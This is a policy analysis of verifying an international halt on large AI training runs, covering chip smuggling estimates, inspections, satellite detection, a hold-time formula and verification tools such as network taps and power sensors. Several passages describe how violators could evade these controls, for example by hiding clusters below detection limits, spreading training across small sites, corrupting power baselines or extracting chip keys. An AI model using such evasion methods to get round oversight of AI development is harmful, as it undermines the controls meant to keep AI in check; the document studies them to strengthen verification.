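The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives some evidence of how well supply controls work against a determined buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

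Epoch AI reached that figure in two ways. The first starts with the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for allegations that may be false, chips that may never have reached China, and smuggling that nobody has noticed. The last adjustment matters most and is largely a guess. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This method gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles, and gives 700,000.

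Earlier estimates are of a similar size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the figure for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for restricted chips in three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though its researchers called the data patchy. These estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI modeled its count of dealers on the CNAS work and several cases appear on both sides of Epoch AI's own calculation.

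Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the documented total. American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list remain unproven in court. If they are broadly right, the largest losses happened where a buyer received tens of thousands of chips and no outsider kept count of them afterwards. A chip registry with inspections at the destination is well suited to catching losses of this kind. It would do less about the many small dealers, some of whom sell a few dozen chips a month.

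Comparing two countries' customs records can also expose leaks. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling. This check costs little, but it detects leaks months after the chips have moved.

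A joint halt might leak less than the export controls have. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and Beijing has had no duty to help Washington stop the trade. Under a joint halt it would have that duty, and every legal sale would leave a record. Washington's rules have also shifted with its trade policy. It required licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) recounts that in December Washington announced plans to approve sales of the stronger H200. Smugglers and their customers could expect a treaty's rules to change less often.

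But a halt can also tolerate much less leakage than the export controls can. The controls are meant to keep China behind, and a loss of 3 percent does not defeat that purpose. Under an agreement that bans runs of 10^24 FLOP, 660,000 H100-equivalents could fill 66 sites of 10,000, each able to break the ban in three days. Many of these chips probably sit in ordinary commercial data centers, whose owners could declare them. That would mean admitting to purchases that broke American law, so negotiators would probably need to offer an amnesty. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy up chips or subsidize electricity for owners who come forward.

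### Declared sites

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Since 2022, about 72 percent of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The United States would therefore have far more to declare than China, and foreign inspectors would spend most of their time in American data centers. They would find some Chinese work there too, because Chinese companies rent chips in Western data centers. One of the two estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes these rented chips and puts the compute available to China at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

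The MIRI draft would have each country hand over a register of its clusters and update it every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips, and how they are connected. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras, and they could start almost at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most verification tools still need years of research, but that physical access can often take their place. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear facilities in a similar way, using more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 other sensors, along with over 23,000 seals.

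Cameras and chip counts show that the chips are still in the building, but not what they are doing. To find that out, inspectors would at first rely on power, heat and network traffic readings taken outside the chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such readings could distinguish training from other work if a government were trying to mislead the inspectors. They think the method becomes more feasible if inspectors can briefly see the code and record what permitted work looks like. A stronger measure is to slow the connections between chips. Inspectors could, for example, let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but give the group only a slow link to the outside. This requires only small changes to existing equipment, but training methods that need little bandwidth make it less effective. More precise workload checks would have to come later.

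If none of this gave enough assurance, the draft would require owners to switch the hardware off. This is the most reliable control, and it is easy to check because the site's power draw should fall to almost nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten add that when chips sit together in one facility, the operator can cut power to all of them from a single point. A shutdown would hurt the site's users, but even the threat of one would give owners a reason to accept close inspection, since by refusing they would risk losing the income from the whole site.

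Monitoring detects violations but does not stop them. At 40 percent of top speed, a declared site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, possibly before anyone had agreed on what the readings meant. A run a hundred times larger would take 29 days. Inspectors who live near the site and check it daily therefore have a good chance of stopping the runs that governments fear most, but are unlikely to catch every small breach in time. Stopping a run also depends on someone acting on the warning, a step that Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

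Monitoring is weakest at military and intelligence data centers. The draft gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites and relies more on automated methods there. No government would sign without some such exception, yet these sites are also the most natural place for a secret training project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal inspections could hurt the agreement if members see them as unfair.

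Data-center monitoring requires more cooperation than any other early control. Resident inspectors are normal within a country, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear plant. It would be much harder for a country to accept inspectors from a rival power in buildings full of trade secrets and customers' data. Governments would also need power over private owners, particularly to move small clusters into monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain and compensate the owners.

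### The search for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* treats 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5 percent of the total. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

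It is possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of individual data centers covers only 15 percent of the total, though it is limited to very large sites and public sources. Intelligence agencies can surely do better, but how much better is not public.

Satellites are the best tool for finding large sites because any government can use them without permission. Their images reveal data centers mainly through cooling equipment. A data center with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters but must shed about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Few buildings of that size have either. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as neighboring buildings,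 so it doesn't distinguish them.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Cooling visible from outside | Other buildings that have it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings | 9.5 months |

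Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much worse below that. Their evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes from Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier, a 2025 program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the only four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. It wasn't tested on any site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Cooling equipment also changes at about 5 to 10 megawatts, which is a separate reason to expect detection to get worse there. A worldwide search would also depend on how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centers.

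The number of chips that 10 megawatts can run also varies. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per H100, which gives 10,000 chips, but counting servers and cooling lowers that to about 7,000. Less efficient chips are easier to spot because they use more power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images of the site and its cooling equipment, that a data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips and needs 170 megawatts for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A secret site with the same chips would reach 10 megawatts with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents.

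Electricity records can narrow the search, but using them requires help from the country's utilities. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centers draw a steady load day and night. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also do this, so inspectors would still have to visit sites to tell them apart. They could visit all the large ones. A 2023 estimate, probably too low, puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. If 50 teams each checked one site a week, they would finish the higher number in about six months. The same estimate puts the number above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 chips, at 10,000 to 30,000, which could take the 50 teams more than eleven years.

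All of these signals are weaker when the owner deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. People are then a better source than images, because a large secret project needs researchers, builders, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk if the agreement protects them. Small sites are harder to detect this way too, because they employ fewer people.

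A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, would need almost eight years to exceed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP but only three days to exceed MIRI's limit. MIRI's *Summary* also points out that monitoring only large sites gives cheaters a reason to spread a training run across many small ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain, with the search for secret data centers as a supplement. To find chips already sold, investigators would go through several years of sales records from chipmakers, server companies and distributors, then ask each buyer to show where the chips are now.

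Unlike the other controls, a thorough search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, because the hidden stock is largest on the day the halt begins if no new chips escape. After that, the stock should shrink as inspectors find sites and old chips fail, since AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years. But as the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls, the remaining chips become more useful for prohibited work.

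## How long the first controls can hold

As long as governments keep enforcing the halt, it holds roughly until hidden chips can supply enough compute for a dangerous training run. The amount needed falls as algorithms improve.

### The formula

Suppose a dangerous model takes R0 FLOP to train on the day the halt begins, and better methods divide that requirement by g each year. After t years it is R0/g^t. A hidden cluster of N H100-equivalents, running at 40 percent of top speed, performs N × 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. A year has 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the cluster supplies about N × 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year. It can start a successful one-year run once that supply equals the requirement, which happens after

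t = ln(R0 / (N × 1.26 × 10^22)) / ln g years.

Nobody knows R0. If it is 10^27 FLOP, a value chosen only for illustration, 10,000 hidden chips supply about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, about an eighth of the requirement. At g = 3, the requirement falls to that level in about 1.9 years.

| Yearly fall in required compute (g) | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
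| 1.5 | 10.8 years | 5.1 years | At once |
| 2 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | At once |
| 3 | 4.0 years | 1.9 years | At once |
| 10 | 1.9 years | 0.9 years | At once |
| 20 | 1.5 years | 0.7 years | At once |

These are the times until a run could begin, so inspectors would have up to another year to find the site before the model was finished. With 100,000 chips, the run would take nine and a half months.

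Hold time therefore depends mostly on g and on the size of the largest cluster that can stay hidden. If inspectors reduce that size from 10,000 chips to 1,000, they gain 2.1 years at g = 3 but only one year at g = 10. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, which would mean hold times from 1.9 years down to zero. An error in R0 matters just as much. If a dangerous model needs only 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 chips are already enough to train it.

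The formula doesn't cover smaller banned runs, which could happen much sooner. It also implies that delaying a halt by a year shortens the time it can hold by a year, even if nobody hides another chip, because the requirement falls before a halt as well as during it.

### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers agree that the requirement falls quickly, but their estimates of g vary widely. The best-known figure, threefold a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, estimates about sixfold with its main method and tenfold when it directly compares models of similar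 ability.

Aaron Scher of MIRI got higher estimates from models released between 2023 and 2025. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of almost 60-fold. His own guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. A critic on the forum where he posted the analysis argued that the method was unreliable because its detailed results ran from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold. The critic added that developers may tune newer models to the tests. But the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13-fold.

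Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), also by Ho, reviews this evidence, calls it "pretty shoddy", and estimates a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. If that is right, the 10,000-chip hold lasts about 11 months instead of 1.9 years.

But the higher estimates may not apply to a halt. Scher measured how fast developers catch up to a capability that someone else has already reached. Those developers know the capability is possible, and they can train on text from the earlier model. Ho notes that such copying saves compute but doesn't let a developer go beyond the model being copied. A secret project trying to surpass every existing model would have nothing to copy, so the lower estimates probably fit it better. If a company had already trained a dangerous model and kept it private, the higher estimates would apply to anyone who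 stole it or queried it at length.

A halt might also lower g by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. In small experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds generally, a ban on larger runs would stop some of the progress that researchers have credited to new ideas. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23. Ho also observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily, and a halt would not stop people from improving data.

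### What AI-assisted research has changed

AI now does much of the work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI had roughly quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks both numbers overstate the gain. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Records of finished work show a smaller but clear change. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

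None of these numbers measures g. A researcher who writes four times as much code still has to wait for chips to run experiments, so the extra output may not reduce the compute requirement proportionally. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, METR found no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months and considered the risk of still faster acceleration significant. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

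AI has clearly sped up the work, but no one has publicly measured its effect on g, and most estimates of g are based on models from before 2026. If two years of algorithmic progress at the historical pace arrived in one, g would rise from 3 to 9 and the 10,000-chip hold would shrink to 11 months. A halt that lets people keep using existing models would still allow AI to speed up the work.

### Training across distant sites

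In an ordinary large training run, chips constantly exchange results over very fast connections, so companies put them in one building. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites compress, exchange and average their changes. This needs so little communication that an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

If hidden sites can work together, N depends more on the total number of hidden chips than on the largest single cluster, and inspectors are worst at finding small sites. Splitting the work across sites is less efficient, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and averaging them wastes some of the work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports a simulation in which this effect alone leaves between 15 and 90 percent of the compute useful, depending on the size of the model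 and the number of copies. If a third of it is useful, 30,000 scattered chips do the work of 10,000 in one place. At g = 3, a project without the extra chips could make up the difference by waiting a year.

Rahman concludes that such runs could use clusters too small to need registration and still exceed every compute threshold in existing or proposed rules. The largest published run of this type used only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit and 2,000 times less than the example's R0. Rahman bases his efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies and extrapolates them to as many as 250 times that number. He also assumes the violator never runs short of good training data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) called it unclear whether the approach could keep up with frontier training.

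Progress has been quick, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups had by then trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The record run that Rahman describes produced a model with 73 billion parameters.

Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic. He puts more trust in whistleblowers and in chip tracking, since a training run scattered across sites needs more chips in total. He also proposes basing MIRI's registration rule on a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because memory limits the size of the model each site can hold.

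### Further training and new chips

Further training starts from an existing model, so it takes far less compute than training a new one from scratch. MIRI's draft sets a lower cap for it, 10^23 FLOP, but 100 hidden H100s could reach that in a month. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that the further training behind early reasoning models improved scores on some science and mathematics tests as much as about ten times more compute would have. If a similar gain carried over to dangerous capabilities, it would shorten the hold by 2.1 years at g = 3, which is more than the entire hold in the 10,000-chip case.

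A secret project would need to start with a copy of a strong model. Getting one is easy for the company that made the model, and probably for that company's government. Others could start from a published model. *The Closing Window* puts the largest of these at about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. People can also get better results from a finished model without more training by letting it run longer on each problem. Doing this on a dangerous scale may take a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

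New chips raise N, which shortens the time the controls can hold. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose production continued at that rate during a halt and 1 percent of it went missing. A project that started with 10,000 hidden chips would gain 20,000 more each quarter. If it could use them all together, at g = 3 it could begin its run in less than six months instead of 1.9 years. Leakage from this one supplier would alone make a strong case for stopping production wherever tracking is poor.

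### Restricting research to slow the fall

If better algorithms shorten the time the first controls can hold, governments could extend it by restricting research on algorithms. Halting large training runs alone would let much of AI progress continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. Threefold yearly gains in efficiency bring the combined increase to 15-fold. Stopping the growth in compute would still leave the threefold gains, or about 40 percent of the previous pace on a logarithmic scale. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

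Even an imperfect research ban would help. Lowering g from 3 to 2 lengthens the 10,000-chip hold to three years. A ban that halved the pace of research would lower g to about 1.7 and make the hold 3.8 years, double what it is at a g of 3. After corresponding with the MIRI treaty's drafters, Rahman assumes that efficiency would still improve by 50 percent a year under it, which gives a hold of 5.1 years. Nobody has tried such a treaty, however, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans among the questions for future study.

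The figure of 5.1 years is also slightly too high. Long training runs are a poor choice when algorithms improve quickly, because a rival who starts later with better methods finishes first, but they make sense again when progress slows. At g = 1.5, a violator who trained for two years could finish 5.4 years into the halt, about eight months sooner than with a one-year run.

Scher and colleagues worry as much about sudden jumps as about the average rate. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of that size during a halt would remove 1.8 of the 1.9 years at once, perhaps with no warning.

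Research is much harder to check than chips, because it needs no cooling towers and its result may be a few pages of code. Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which makes it more practical to keep track of them and to use the draft treaty's interviews and whistleblower protections. Inspectors could also check the medium-sized training runs that the treaty permits for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of banned research. *The Closing Window* adds that a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers into a secret program without anyone noticing.

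These measures would work better against some violators than others. A small group that depends on published discoveries would slow down as soon as companies and universities stopped publishing. But a government is the violator most likely to have 10,000 hidden chips, and one with its own classified laboratory could carry on and refuse to admit inspectors on grounds of national security. Researchers might also move to countries outside the agreement.

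A research ban is even harder to enforce when AI systems can do research, because interviews and employment records cover only people. Governments would have to check what existing models were working on, which is a form of workload verification, one of the things the halt is supposed to provide time to build. They would still have some control through chips, since experiments on new methods need chips and most of the world's chips would be at monitored sites. A research ban can therefore make the first controls last longer, perhaps by years, but much less reliably than finding hidden chips does.

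### Political support

A government could abandon the halt even if inspectors did everything right. Support for slowing AI was unusually strong in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traced it to a series of alarming disclosures, including the break-in at Hugging Face, after which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a need to pace development. The same article estimated that about 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI.

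A working halt would probably weaken its own support, because without new frontier models there should be fewer frightening disclosures, while investors and companies would keep losing money. *The Closing Window* expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and people to become more dependent on AI. It also warns that a war between the United States and China could end cooperation. Job losses and misuse of existing models would increase support for the halt, and letting people keep the AI they already use would make it easier to bear.

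The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is a discouraging precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban, but the talks stalled over inspections. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The pause had lasted just under three years, and no verification system was ready when it ended.

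Political collapse doesn't follow a steady rate like g, but even a modest yearly risk adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance each year that Washington or Beijing abandons the halt. The halt would then have only about an even chance of lasting three years, however few chips were hidden.

### Published estimates

Few researchers have put a number on how long a halt could last, and those who have were describing different arrangements.

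| Source | Arrangement | How long it might last | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States pauses alone | About six months | The nearest Chinese company catches up |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China halt, but do not enforce it elsewhere | Probably a couple of years | The next closest developer catches up |
| *The Closing Window* | A halt without limits on research | A few months | Better algorithms |
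| Gan | Two countries pause while the number of chips keeps growing | 18.9 months in one example | Cheating becomes too quick to answer |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Rules that rely on spotting large training sites | Possibly less than a decade | Training spreads over many small sites |

*The Closing Window* gives a shorter estimate than most of the formula's results because it estimates when AI progress would resume at all, including through permitted runs. The formula estimates when a hidden project could train one particular dangerous model. Scher and colleagues assume that other developers keep working in the open, so their estimates are of little use for judging a halt that every country enforces.

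Scher and colleagues give no number for how long a halt of that kind could last, and they concede that it may be shorter than they think necessary. They write that leaders might eventually have to weigh the danger that a secret project succeeds despite the agreement against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

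## What has to be built before training can resume

Governments can avoid that choice if a working verification regime is ready before the halt fails. The regime has to do more than the halt's first controls. Once training resumes, an inspector who finds a large training run has to establish that it is the run the company declared, that it follows the rules, and that the chips are running nothing else. She has to do this without seeing the model, data or code, because a rival government that got hold of them could copy years of work.

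*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared models came from the declared training, that the models have the properties the rules require, that owners have accounted for all the computing in known data centers, and that nobody has hidden chips. Resumed training needs all four checks, while a halt mainly needs the last two.

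AI activity could resume in two steps, first inference and then verified training. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes checks that chips only run permitted models from checks that training stays within agreed limits, and considers the training checks arguably more demanding. AI 2040, a plan she cites, would follow this two-step order. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting down data centers, because no workload checks are ready to deploy. Inference checks would let owners switch their chips back on, but the moratorium would end only when inspectors could also check training.

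### A chip registry and location checks

During the halt, governments start a registry that combines factory records, sales records and inspectors' counts to work out how many chips each site has. That number determines the maximum compute the site can perform in a month, and inspectors compare the work a company declares with that maximum. This comparison would not reveal forbidden work done on chips missing from the registry.

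Inspectors can locate chips by visiting, which works now but takes many people. Scher and Thiergart also describe a remote method. Servers around the world send a chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can have another machine answer in the chip's place. The method also gives only a general location, which owners may welcome, but it would not tell inspectors which building to visit.

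Concern about smuggling has already led to a bill and a product. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, starting six months after it became law. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data center owners that can also report where their chips are. Neither was designed for a halt in training. The bill would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most new AI compute ends up, or chips made in China, and data center owners can decline to install Nvidia's software. Beijing is also suspicious of location tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a backdoor, citing American calls for tracking features.

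### Recorders on network links

A chip registry shows how much work a site could do, but to learn what work it did, inspectors need a record that the owner cannot alter. A network tap provides one by copying the light in a fiber-optic cable. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that owners can retrofit taps to any existing AI data center, which they cannot do with new features inside chips.

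No company would let a foreign government keep a copy of its traffic, so the tap turns each group of data packets into a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Each hash commits the owner to the original data, because altered or substituted data would no longer match it.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes such a system for two governments that distrust each other's electronics. The owner receives a copy of everything the tap sends out and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap has leaked nothing. The owner's equipment also converts the tap's light signal to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light. Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts. The most basic splitter is two fused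 strands of glass, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

Training is harder to record than inference. For inference, a fence around a few hundred chips can enclose all the fast internal traffic, and little more than text crosses the boundary. A training run needs either a fence around the whole cluster or taps on the internal links, which carry far more data. Cankaya thinks inspectors could probably only sample that data. The fence must also stop data from leaving by radio or sound, which requires sensors and guards.

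*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes laboratory tests of hashing all the traffic on a link that carries 400 gigabits a second. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when packets held 1,500 bytes or more, but fell behind at 512 bytes and below. This is encouraging for training traffic, because data centers often use 9,000-byte packets for large transfers. But every link would need its own server, and a more compact network card reached only 162 gigabits a second. Some new data centers are also installing links four times as fast as the one tested, and suitable hardware for those is scarce.

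The tests also do not match the design. The hash functions that kept up at 1,500 bytes use a secret key, and Amodo Design sees an advantage in giving it only to the inspectors' device, because the owner then cannot forge a record. But in Cankaya's design, the owner has to recompute the hashes. With at least one of these functions, an owner who has the key could construct different data with the same hash. The one function in the live tests that needs no key kept up only at 9,000 bytes. Engineers could probably solve this with faster hardware, but they must do it before anyone relies on the record.

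### Sensors on power lines

Power sensors offer a separate check, because a chip's electric current changes with the work it does. Scher and Thiergart had suggested that inspectors first record what permitted work looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested that idea on one Nvidia H200 chip hosted by Amodo.

Kimpson clamped a sensor to a chip's power supply and recorded the current it drew while idle or running a small language model. A detection program was fitted only to those recordings and flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 training episodes hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier programs were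 fitted to examples of training, and their detection rates fell to about half on some disguises missing from those examples.

A real data center would produce many more false alarms. If each of 10,000 chips produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. They could ignore alarms from single chips, since a dangerous run needs many chips at once, but engineers would have to test this on a large cluster to learn how well it works. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, and the experiment did not include an owner who adjusted the disguise to beat this program.

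A dishonest owner could also corrupt the recording of permitted work by running training during it. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training. Inspectors testing the program would have had no reason to suspect a fault, because it raised no alarm on permitted work and still flagged ordinary, undisguised training. Inspectors therefore have to control what the chips run during the recording.

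The experiment counted all training as forbidden, which is appropriate for a halt on training or for a site licensed only to run models. It did not test whether measurements of the current can be used to distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can confirm a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the model at that moment. Another computer that starts from one checkpoint, with the same code and data, should arrive at the next. If it does, the company did that part of the work as declared. Inspectors can choose the parts at random after the company has committed to all of them, so the company cannot prepare only the ones they will check.

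Even when no one cheats, two computers running the same computation may get slightly different results. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and these differences grow over many training steps. Companies can use software that fixes the order, or inspectors can accept small differences, which gives a cheat some room to hide. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system, still under construction, that addresses this problem for inference. It combines network taps on one rack of H200s with DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers despite small numerical differences.

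Even if re-running the training gives a perfect match, it proves only that the declared code and data produced the declared model. It does not show that the chips did nothing else. A company might also have written the code to disguise what the model is for, and Baker and colleagues list tests for such deceptive code and data among the unsolved research problems.

### A facility that both sides can trust

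The samples contain the company's secrets, so the location of the re-running matters a great deal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, proposes a neutral data center that both governments build, inspect and guard. The company would send in encrypted data, the inspectors would send in the hashes and their own secret tests, and only the results would come out.

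Scher and Thiergart call computers that rival states both trust "a tall order". Cankaya would avoid them altogether, because nobody can prove that an advanced chip has no hidden flaw. Researchers have sabotaged a chip just by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and the change was almost invisible even under an electron microscope. Arms control engineers spent three decades trying to build trusted electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

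Instead, Cankaya would put at least three separate sets of computers inside the company's data center, one trusted by the company, one by the inspectors, and one by a third party. All of them would run the same check, and a result could leave the data center only if they agreed. This protects secrets better, but not perfectly. A device rigged to give a wrong answer could block a result, and the choice of when to do so would leak one bit of information each time. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

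Inspectors could more easily do without the facility if a company could prove its claims mathematically. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports progress on cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular response, and suggests they could help verify rules on the pace of AI. Those proofs cover running a model, so inspectors would still need somewhere to recompute training. Neither the neutral data center nor Cankaya's version exists yet.

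### One run from declaration to result

This example uses assumed numbers to show how the parts fit together. A company wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, which takes 10^25 FLOP. Its site has 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the run lasts 29 days at 40 percent of top speed.

1. The company declares the size of the run and gives inspectors hashes of its code and data. It agrees to save a checkpoint every 42 minutes, which divides the run into 1,000 segments.
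2. Training data enters the cluster through a network tap, and checkpoints leave for storage through the same tap. Inspectors receive the hashes. The company stores the checkpoints, which take up roughly 1.4 petabytes.
3. After the run, inspectors draw 30 segments at random.
4. The company loads the code, data and starting checkpoint for each of these segments into the shared facility. The facility confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training and compares the outcome with the next checkpoint. With 1,000 H100-equivalents it needs about seven hours per segment, or nine days for all 30.
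5. The facility tells both sides which segments passed and which failed, and nothing more.

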